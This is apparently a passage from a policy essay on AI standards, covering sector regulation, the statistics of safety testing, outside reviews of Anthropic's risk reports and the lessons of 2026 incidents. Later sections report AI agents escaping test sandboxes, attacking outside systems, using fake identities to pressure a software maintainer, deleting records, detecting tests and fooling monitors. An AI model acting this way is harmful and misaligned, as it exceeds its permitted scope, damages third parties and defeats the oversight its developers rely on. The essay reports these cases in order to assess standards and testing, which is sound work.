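The requirement for overall safety is looser. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, and a footnote suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on current accident data. No company could confirm that figure by test driving before launch, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death. A hundred cars running ten hours a day would need 82 years to drive that long. Regulators therefore have to rely partly on simulation and on how the vehicles perform after sale.

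The EU is moving fastest on automated valet parking, the easiest case because the vehicle moves at low speed in a small, known area. In March 2026 the Commission removed the limit on how many vehicles with this feature manufacturers could sell, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The United States has been slower to settle its voluntary guidance. Its road safety agency opened a consultation on updating it in July 2026, and comments close a year later (GlobalAutoRegs).

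Yoo prefers voluntary standards to regulation. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue that private bodies have more expertise and can respond faster. They concede that industry may capture these bodies and that detailed specifications go out of date sooner. But the firmest standards in these two sectors come from binding EU rules and from trials that a regulator reviews. This supports Yoo's case for separate sector standards better than the case for leaving them to private bodies.

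### One model in many products

The main difficulty for the sector approach is that one general-purpose model can be used in many sectors. A hospital's note-taking software, a bank's complaints system and a recruiter's CV tool may all use the same model. If it makes errors with a particular dialect, three regulators could each see a few of them without realising that the errors share a cause. The developer can't test for every use either, because customers invent many of them after release.

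In *Repurposing the Wheel*, Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) studied how five fields, including banking and medical devices, developed their standards. They agree that AI depends heavily on its application, but warn of risks from the links between systems and recommend that operators of critical infrastructure track them. A power company and a water company that each pass their own sector's tests could still fail on the same day because both depend on one model.

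Some dangers arise before a model is used in any sector. Models still under test have acted on outside systems, and a thief could copy a model before anyone had sold it to a hospital or a carmaker. A medical or road safety regulator would have no reason to inspect the developer at that stage.

Other uses fall outside sector rules even after release. In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that offers users personal wellness advice. The company said the feature did not need FDA review before sale, according to MedTech Dive. People can also ask an ordinary chatbot the same questions.

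Sector bodies are also not always quicker than general ones. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN vehicle rules took about ten years. Presenters at the workshops that Narayanan and colleagues describe said American workplace safety rules can take 10 to 12 years.

### Dividing the work between model and use

Yoo concedes that some core requirements may work across several industries, so a compromise is possible. General standards would cover the model, including its security, training data, dangerous abilities and how its developer announces changes, while sector standards would cover how well the finished product must work, and for whom. The EU's AI Act already has separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. The FDA is considering a similar split, in which the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device regardless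 of who made the model inside it.

The developer of a model and the company that builds on it are most likely to leave a responsibility unmet when the model changes. Suppose a small company uses another firm's model to build a tool that helps nurses decide which patients to see first, and the tool does well in a trial in March. In June the developer updates the model. The tool may now give different answers, even though the company hasn't changed its own code. The company is responsible for testing the tool again but may not know that the model has changed. A change control plan is little help, because the company can't describe in advance a change that someone else will make.

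The FDA has asked for ideas on contracts and technical controls that would detect such updates. The company could insist on keeping the old version, but only until the developer withdraws it. Yoo expects liability to help, because the firm that sells the final product bears most of it and so has a strong reason to demand reliable parts. That is plausible for a large carmaker, but a company with 30 staff has little power to set terms for a frontier developer.

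Information about training can also get lost. The FDA told its advisers that device makers typically can't know everything in the data used to train a model they did not train themselves. If those data included the questions in the device maker's safety test, a high score might show only that the model remembered the answers.

The FDA's proposed remedy is a "master file". A model developer would send it to the agency in confidence, and device makers could cite it with the developer's permission. This would protect trade secrets and save each device maker from asking for the same information. But the file would be voluntary, and a developer that earns little from medical customers may not submit one. Submitting a file would not mean that the model was approved, and the device maker would remain responsible, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework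 for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The EU's vehicle rules already deal with part of this problem. The manufacturer is responsible for the driving system throughout its life, and the vehicle must record which software version was running when a safety event occurred. But a hospital that uses a model over the internet may be unable to find out which version gave a nurse bad advice. A general standard could require developers to number their versions and give notice before changing or withdrawing one. This would cost developers fairly little, and regulators in every sector could build on it.

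## Can anyone check that a standard has been met?

A rule that developers must number the versions of their models would be easy to enforce, because any customer could see whether a model had a version number. It would be much harder to enforce a rule that a model must not help people carry out cyberattacks, because someone would have to decide how much help is too much, choose which requests to try, and find out whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

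A requirement is weak if nobody can reliably test whether it has been met. Much of the disagreement about general standards arises because people are thinking of requirements that differ in how easily they can be tested. People who want to rely on NIST and ISO now are mostly thinking of requirements that an auditor can check from records. Supporters of sector standards can point to products that a technician can test on a track or a doctor in a clinic. Those who would wait are usually thinking of frontier models, where experts still disagree about what the tests measure.

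### Documents, procedures and safety

An inspector who visited the employer with the CV-screening software could check three quite different things.

| Question | What the inspector does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | Asks for the employer's policy on testing for bias | Whether anyone follows it |
| Did staff follow the procedure? | Compares the test records with the policy and interviews the people who ran the test | Whether the test could have found the problem |
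| Is the system safe? | Measures the software's results on applicants like the employer's own | Whether the results will hold next year, or for groups the test left out |

An employer can show that it has a policy by emailing a copy, which takes a minute, but an audit of its procedures may take days. Measuring safety also requires suitable data and a pass mark. A certificate from an auditor who follows ISO/IEC 42006 covers only documents and procedures, and the draft European standard on risk management sets no acceptable level of risk.

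Frontier developers' safety frameworks address what models can do, but an outsider can usually confirm only that a framework exists and that the company reports having followed it. Outsiders can't even read the White House's testing framework. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued, the administration agreed in September to produce records about the framework but then declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

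### How many tests it takes

Suppose a model passes all 300 of its safety tests. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of passing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

To show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company needs to run about 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 474,000 to support the same claim. Running only 300 tests without a failure leaves room for a failure rate of about 1 in 100. At that rate, a model that handles ten million requests a day could fail 100,000 times a day. It would still fail 100 times a day at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

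A computer can send 300,000 prompts fairly quickly, but grading the answers takes much longer. At two minutes each, one person would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of work. Developers often use another model to grade them instead, which introduces its own errors. If the grader misses half of all failures, the true failure rate could be twice the calculated bound.

The tests must also be independent, and many are not. A company might produce 300 prompts by writing ten versions of each of 30 questions. If the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the company has effectively run 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10%.

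Ordinary benchmark scores are uncertain for similar reasons. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, has only 198 questions, so a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a rival that scores 88% may be just as good. In February 2026 NIST published a statistical method for estimating such margins and tried it on the scores of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. The method allows for some questions being harder than others, and NIST found that in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better statistics can help a buyer judge how far to trust a score on science questions, but they don't show whether a model that answers those questions well will also do the buyer's own work well.

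### Why real tests are weaker still

These calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of real use. Developers tend to write clear test prompts about problems they have already thought of, while users make spelling mistakes, paste in long documents and ask about things nobody expected. Attackers are a bigger problem, because they search for the rare prompt that works and can then share it, so even a failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against them.

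Long tasks are especially hard to test. Testing whether a model can do a week of an engineer's work means writing a task of that length and usually paying an engineer to do it for comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tests how well they can do AI research and development. The title of a November METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

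Some models can also detect when they are being tested. A test scenario may contain an invented company, an oddly convenient chance to misbehave or a request that no real customer would make. If a model behaves well only when it detects such signs, more tests of the same kind don't help. Even 300,000 tests without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate only for situations that look like tests to the model.

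The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that models distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding, along with experiments in which models answered harmful requests dishonestly and fooled every monitor the researchers tried. The monitors judged only the models' output, so they counted attacks as successful when the answers would not have worked. Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

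In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

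### NIST's work on testing

NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, addresses the more ordinary faults by covering how to choose a benchmark that fits the purpose, run it and report the results. A supplier that followed it and reported "95% accurate" would also tell the employer which version of the model it tested, what questions it used and how uncertain the result was.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of AI agents. Reliability matters because two agents with the same average score can fail in very different ways. One agent that completes 90% of its tasks might always fail at the same 10%, which a company could learn to give to a person. Another might have a one-in-ten chance of failing at each task, so it would complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time.

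The July guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to the NIST draft for more on testing agents. The guidance excludes how to interpret results, so even if an evaluator follows it carefully and produces a sound score, the buyer will have to look elsewhere to learn what the score means.

Another problem is that a benchmark score may reflect memory instead of ability if the questions and answers were in the model's training data. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, a 2025 transparency index found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. To prevent such overlap, NIST's new platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, keeps its test data secret and runs the models in a closed environment (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

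The platform opened in late July, soon after reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* links the launch to the renewed scrutiny of testing that followed those reports. But the platform would not have caught that behaviour, because its first phase covers image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, where tests mainly check whether the model gets the answer right. The platform is a good template for performance standards, and NIST could use secret test data in other fields too, though it will need fresh data as developers learn from their scores.

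### What a trial with 153 people could show

Some dangers depend mainly on how much a model adds to what a person can already do. A model may pass a biology exam and still be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The most direct test is to give some people the model and others only the usual resources, then compare their results.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices in a real laboratory to work with help from AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

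This is useful evidence against a very large effect, but it does not show that the models were no help. Only about nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so the comparison is imprecise. A trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. When the researchers combined results from separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62.

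The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By then developers had released newer models, and the results may not apply to them. A company that releases a model every few months can't wait for a trial like this each time, and few companies could find 640 suitable volunteers. Running occasional large trials would be more realistic. Their results could be used to find out which quicker tests predict what people can really do.

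CAISSI is drafting guidance on how to measure this kind of effect, called uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November. Common practices could make studies much easier to compare. At present, one team might compare AI users with people who have internet access, while another compares them with people who have only a textbook. The second team would probably find a larger effect from the same model.

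### METR's reviews of Anthropic

If the public can't repeat a company's tests, an independent expert could examine the evidence for them. Anthropic has allowed this more than most developers. In its August report, it argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The conclusion could therefore become wrong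 as the models improve, and the same methods might not reveal the change.

The review was also limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could easily have been too confident in that monitoring.

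In November METR published two more assessments, both about AI that speeds up AI research. This time it had access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Even with its access, METR could not be certain, partly because the evidence was ambiguous even to Anthropic's staff.

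Greater access also came with more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

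Outside review can still be useful on these terms. METR was more critical of Anthropic's previous report on automated research, from February, and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. One of its objections, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), was that the argument did not account for a large speed-up in research before full automation. METR wrote one review of the report as it stood in April and another that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. But a company that invites a reviewer can set the terms, and there are no accepted rules for how much a reviewer must see before calling a model's risk low.

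### Evaluations used as standards

Companies and governments refer to evaluations as if passing one meant meeting a standard. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), an essay in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, objects that a formal standard rests on agreement among experts, whereas people outside a company may never have agreed to its evaluation.

Abdu and Jacobs think this gives AI companies authority they haven't earned. A company can design a test, use the score to advertise its model and then offer the same score as evidence that regulators need not act. The practice also replaces one kind of expert with another. When GPT-4 passed the bar exam, headlines suggested it could do a lawyer's job, although the exam covers only part of that job. Similarly, a developer that measures "fairness" with a set of prompts makes a decision that specialists in civil rights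 or consumer protection might have made differently.

One reply is that somebody has to invent a test before a committee can agree on it. Abdu and Jacobs accept that tests and standards have been closely linked in other technical fields, so a company's evaluation could reasonably be the first draft of a standard. A regulator that ignored companies' results until a formal standard existed would also know less about the models.

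These are good reasons to use company evaluations as evidence, but they don't justify treating a pass as proof of compliance. For a pass to count as proof, people outside the company would have to agree on what the test measures and what score is good enough. NIST's process is a modest step towards such agreement, because anyone can comment on its drafts. A group of civil rights and civil society organisations supported AI 800-2 in a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and asked NIST to strengthen and expand it. NIST doesn't have to accept their suggestions, and its guidance would still leave companies free to choose their own tests.

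### Making safety claims reproducible

Vishwarupe and colleagues want scientific conferences to demand better evidence. In May 2026 they argued that AI research has an "evidential inversion", in which the more important a safety claim is, the harder it is for anyone to repeat the work behind it. For example, researchers who report a model's score on a set of photographs usually publish the code and test data, but a company may publish only a paragraph to support its claim that outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons.

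Proposed new rules for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, would require authors to list every claim that a frontier model is safe enough, along with the exact version they tested and the test conditions. They would have to publish their prompts, code and scoring rules if they could do so safely. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven people from universities and government AI institutes would examine the material. Authors who couldn't show it even to the panel could mention the result as background, but could not use it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold or fit for release.

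The panel is a reasonable answer to the objection that some tests are too dangerous to publish, since medical ethics boards already review private patient data in a similar way. Reviewers might also leak secrets or favour companies they know. Logging access and excluding anyone who has worked with the authors in the past five years, as the proposal does, would help, though the exclusion may leave few qualified reviewers.

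It is harder to see why companies would take part. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies value a scientific conference's approval enough to accept stricter rules. But the claims that matter most for a release usually appear in a company's own reports, which no conference reviews. Under these rules, Anthropic could still publish its August risk report unchanged. The panel would also start with at most five papers a year, while twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

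Another objection is that repeating a bad test only repeats the bad result. If a model detects that it is being tested, it will probably do so again when an outsider runs the same test. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that scientists normally find such faults through reproducibility. That is partly right, because outsiders who can read the prompts may notice that they look artificial, but someone would still have to design a better test.

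In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that it is too early to talk about verification because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. In its August report, for example, Anthropic claims that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Tests can't confirm that until someone specifies how unlikely it has to be, and in what circumstances.

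Cotra proposes that outside investigators look for new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then try the same safety methods, independent scientists could help write standards, and readers could judge whether the investigators had done a good job. METR tried to do this when it investigated the Hugging Face incident in August, though it published its methods without its prompts or code.

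METR's experience in November shows how difficult this will be. Anthropic removed evidence because competitors might learn from it, which is what Cotra wants publication to achieve. Some of this conflict may be avoidable, because a company can describe how it monitors its models without revealing how it trains them. Where it isn't, the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust the office's judgement instead of the company's.

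## Does following the guidance prevent harm?

An outsider may be able to confirm that a company followed a standard, such as one requiring password changes, without knowing whether the standard made anyone safer. AI standards are so new that there is hardly any direct evidence on whether they reduce harm, so it helps to look at older standards too.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

The most useful study would compare the harm caused by organisations that adopted a standard with the harm caused by similar organisations that did not. For hiring software, researchers could match employers certified to ISO/IEC 42001 with uncertified employers of the same size and industry, then compare how often each group's software rejected qualified applicants. A better design would be for a government to offer to pay for certification and choose the recipients at random. Careful employers would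 then be about equally common among those chosen and those not chosen, so any later difference between the groups would probably come from certification.

No study seems to have compared serious incidents at firms certified to any AI standard with those at uncertified firms. One obstacle is that such incidents are fairly rare. If 5% of uncertified firms had one in a given year and certification cut that to 4%, a study would need about 6,700 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Both groups would also have to report incidents in the same way, but certified firms may report more because they have learned to look for problems.

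The closest work so far is *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), which compares 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and European data protection law. Compliance with the AI Act's provisions was 17 times higher in incidents that the organisation's own monitoring had detected. The paper warns of selection bias. A company that watches its systems closely probably also keeps good records and answers complaints, so the monitoring may not have caused the higher compliance. The sample also includes only cases in which something had already gone wrong, so it can't show how many incidents monitoring prevented.

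### Quality, pollution and computer security

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure with older management standards, which researchers have had much longer to study. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 companies in California, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with a matched group that had not. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO 9001 is about product quality, so perhaps one could expect only a small effect on injuries. The adopters were also much less likely to go out of business, and they grew faster. Either the standard helped them or well-run companies are more likely to adopt it.

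ISO 14001, on environmental management, is a closer comparison because it is meant to protect outsiders. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires a management system and lets each organisation set its own targets. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that counted as major sources of air pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after they allowed for each facility's past emissions and compliance, and for facilities choosing whether to seek certification.

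This is fairly good evidence that a process standard can reduce harm even if it sets no required level of performance. But these facilities already had measurable pollution to reduce, and American regulators required them to control it and could fine them for breaking the rules. Most companies that use AI have no comparable measure of harm and no similar pressure to reduce it.

Responsible Care, a looser scheme that the American chemical industry set up in the 1980s after the Bhopal disaster, did worse. In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. At the time the programme had no outside audits and no real penalties, so it was closer to frontier developers' safety frameworks than to ISO 14001.

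Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is more specific than any of these. A certified organisation must have five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Researchers at Lancaster University also found evidence of why the scheme might work. They checked the controls against 200 known security flaws in small firms' networks, and the controls dealt with nearly all of them, at least in part.

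### How much could better firms explain?

The 92% figure compares organisations that have the controls with others that don't, and careful organisations are more likely to have them. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and that careful firms make 1 claim per 100 firms each year while careless firms make 10. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 30% of the others are, certified firms will make 1.9 claims per 100 and the others 7.3. Certified firms would then make 74% fewer claims even though the certificate prevented no attacks.

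It is harder to explain the full 92% by selection alone. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless firms would have to claim 12.5 times as often as the careful ones. Cyber Essentials therefore probably does prevent some attacks, but the real effect could be much smaller than 92%. Selection can also make certification look less effective than it is, because a firm that has just had a break-in may be keener than most to get certified.

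Levine and Toffel avoided the problem in a later study with Matthew Johnson, published in 2012. California's workplace safety regulator had randomly picked some high-risk workplaces for inspection. Those workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than similar ones it had not picked. These numbers are less impressive than 92% but much easier to believe. They measure the effect of government inspectors who can issue fines, so they are better evidence for enforcement than for certificates.

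Selection effects are probably strong for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, because the first companies to pay for an audit tend to be those with large compliance departments and customers who ask questions. If a study found that certified companies had half as many AI incidents as others, readers would first need to know how the two groups compared before certification.

### Agents that acted outside their tests

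Incidents are a different kind of evidence, because one can ask whether a known practice would have stopped each one. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

AISI asked agents to break into a simulated network in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm. Its general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour.

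In August 2025, AISI had published *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* with a protocol for deciding how far to isolate an agent, including from the internet. It used close network controls in all its other evaluations, but in this one it left internet access open so that agents could download tools. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the judgement quickly enough. It also had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. A week before the alarm, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which might have prompted it to reconsider the risk.

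The practice was therefore available, and AISI did not apply it here. But the written guidance left the degree of isolation to case-by-case decisions by senior staff and technical leads, so a team could follow it and still leave internet access on. AISI notes that open internet access and disabled safety filters were common in tests of this kind. If a committee had written a standard in early 2026 based on what leading evaluators did, it might well have allowed both.

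Anthropic's case is simpler. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, a model downloaded user data from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the tests had been as isolated as everyone intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on this one layer of protection, and that its security work earlier in the year had missed evaluations by third parties. The advice to check that a test environment is actually isolated is old, but nobody had followed it well enough.

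OpenAI's case is more mixed. During tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it did not run its existing monitors on those tests and failed to escalate warning signs that one of its teams had noticed in late May. It could have avoided both failures with what it already had. But the isolation also failed, so the practice of the time was partly unused and partly insufficient.

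The companies' published frameworks would not have helped much because they concentrate on whether a model is safe enough to release. These models caused harm before release, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Nobody was ignoring this gap in the guidance.

### Were the incidents preventable?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research published in July, concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff contributed to it. They met in May, before the summer's disclosures, so they were mostly thinking of other cases, such as the misuse of models for cyberattacks and sexual images.

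The later incidents fit their conclusion reasonably well. Proper isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four, and tighter network controls would probably have prevented AISI's. In OpenAI's case, earlier escalation and monitoring might have stopped the agents before they reached an outside company.

But hindsight makes this kind of judgement too easy, because after any accident investigators can usually find a practice that would have stopped it. They rarely count the tests in which people skipped the same practice and nothing happened, or followed it and something still went wrong. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four. That is reassuring, but it does not show how many of those runs had followed good practice.

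Isolation also does not change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the potential for misbehaviour this severe. When the company recreated one of the scenarios, the Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another new monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. An organisation that follows today's advice on containment is probably safer, but it still depends on the containment working.

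The clearest example of a practice preventing harm is having a person review outside contributions before accepting them, which software projects have long done. In AISI's case, the reviewer rejected the malicious code. AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases. The reviewer was also checking a suspicious stranger's work, which is easier than finding a rare mistake in a trusted tool's output.

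Since the incidents, several organisations have written down more detailed practice. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its less restricted models to:

- keep tests off the internet by default
- confirm before each test that the isolation works
- check that the task can be solved
- tell the model exactly what is out of bounds
- monitor each run as it happens

The key practices US agencies issued in October cover some of the same topics. These lists are based on real failures, which is a good start, but nobody has yet had time to show that following them reduces the number of incidents.

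### An experiment with a safety lead

AI agents can run the same project 30 times under different management, which organisations can't easily do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used this to test ways of organising a team. It compared a single agent doing the whole job with teams of one manager and eight programmers. Within each team, all nine were agents running on the same Claude model. The study used five models and repeated most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times.

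In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. They had two goals: to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The goals were incompatible because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it treated only patients with sepsis and discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. In a second task, they built a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against increasing page views.

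Ordinary teams gave up more safety than single agents did. On the sepsis task, the share of cases the most capable model caught was 59 percentage points lower when it worked as a team. The table shows each arrangement's average improvement over the ordinary team across the five models. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

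| Arrangement | Sepsis task (points) | News task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Written safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any file. On its own, having a safety lead closed the gap on the sepsis task but made almost no difference on the news task. Only the combination of a safety lead and a written safety document was reasonably reliable on both. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Making every programmer responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap either, which raises doubts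 about guidance that calls safety everybody's job.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix the faults they found. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the result was not significant, so the explanation may not be general.

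A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a better decision. Software that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis, but it would cost $4,000 per patient. The researchers used the single agent's choice as their target, which is sensible for testing whether teams change a model's behaviour but is little help in deciding which choice a hospital should prefer. They tested only Anthropic's models, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

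There is good reason to doubt that the result carries over to companies run by people. An agent told that it is the safety lead starts rewriting its colleagues' files at once, and it has no career to protect. A human safety officer may have to overrule a more senior colleague in the week of a launch, often without the authority to make changes directly. People may also keep quiet because they remember what happened to the last person who complained. But people differ from one another more than nine copies of one model do, so someone may speak up without being the designated lead.

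The underlying problem also occurs among people. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. A named person with real authority would therefore plausibly help a human team, and companies could test this by trying the arrangement in some project teams before others.

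### How many organisations follow the guidance

Even an effective practice prevents little harm if few organisations follow it. A reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to find, partly because certifiers can choose whether to take part in ISO's annual survey. Several large companies have announced certificates, including Amazon, whose first covered four named AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic, in January 2025.

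Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate did not prevent the incidents at its evaluation partner, and it would be unfair to expect it to, because it certifies a process. An auditor could reasonably have approved Anthropic's management system without examining how a contractor had set up a test. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI systems.

Outside groups also give frontier developers low marks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade the largest companies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or slightly lower. Companies can dispute the criteria because a campaign group chose them, but the ranking is roughly what one would expect from the companies' published policies.

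These grades are limited evidence about harm, because the two companies with the highest grades were also the two whose models broke into outside systems the following summer. This may only be because they build the most capable models, test them hardest and disclose more. Eight companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in 2025 against 65 criteria, many of them from older safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice from each of its competitors. Most companies could therefore improve their frameworks a good deal without new science, although even the combined version would fall well short of what the researchers think an industry this risky should have.

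## What happens when law relies on unsettled standards

Courts and legislatures sometimes rely on a practice before it has been shown to work. American law uses best practice in three main ways. In negligence cases, courts consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Some statutes protect companies that follow a named framework, much as the European presumption of conformity does. Others require companies to publish a description of the standards they use.

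### Negligence and the missing radios

In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening weather, and four other tows had taken shelter. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and the crews' own radios didn't work. In *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs partly responsible for the losses.

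Radios cost little, were fairly reliable and gave ships a lot of protection. Yet according to the extracts in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a class handout, only one shipping line supplied them. Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, so it "may never set its own tests, however persuasive be its usages". Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, and often good evidence, but the court decides what care is required.

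Courts can treat written standards as evidence of reasonable care. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost his leg after a hospital treated a fracture badly. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider accreditation standards, state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what a careful hospital would do, but none of them settled the question.

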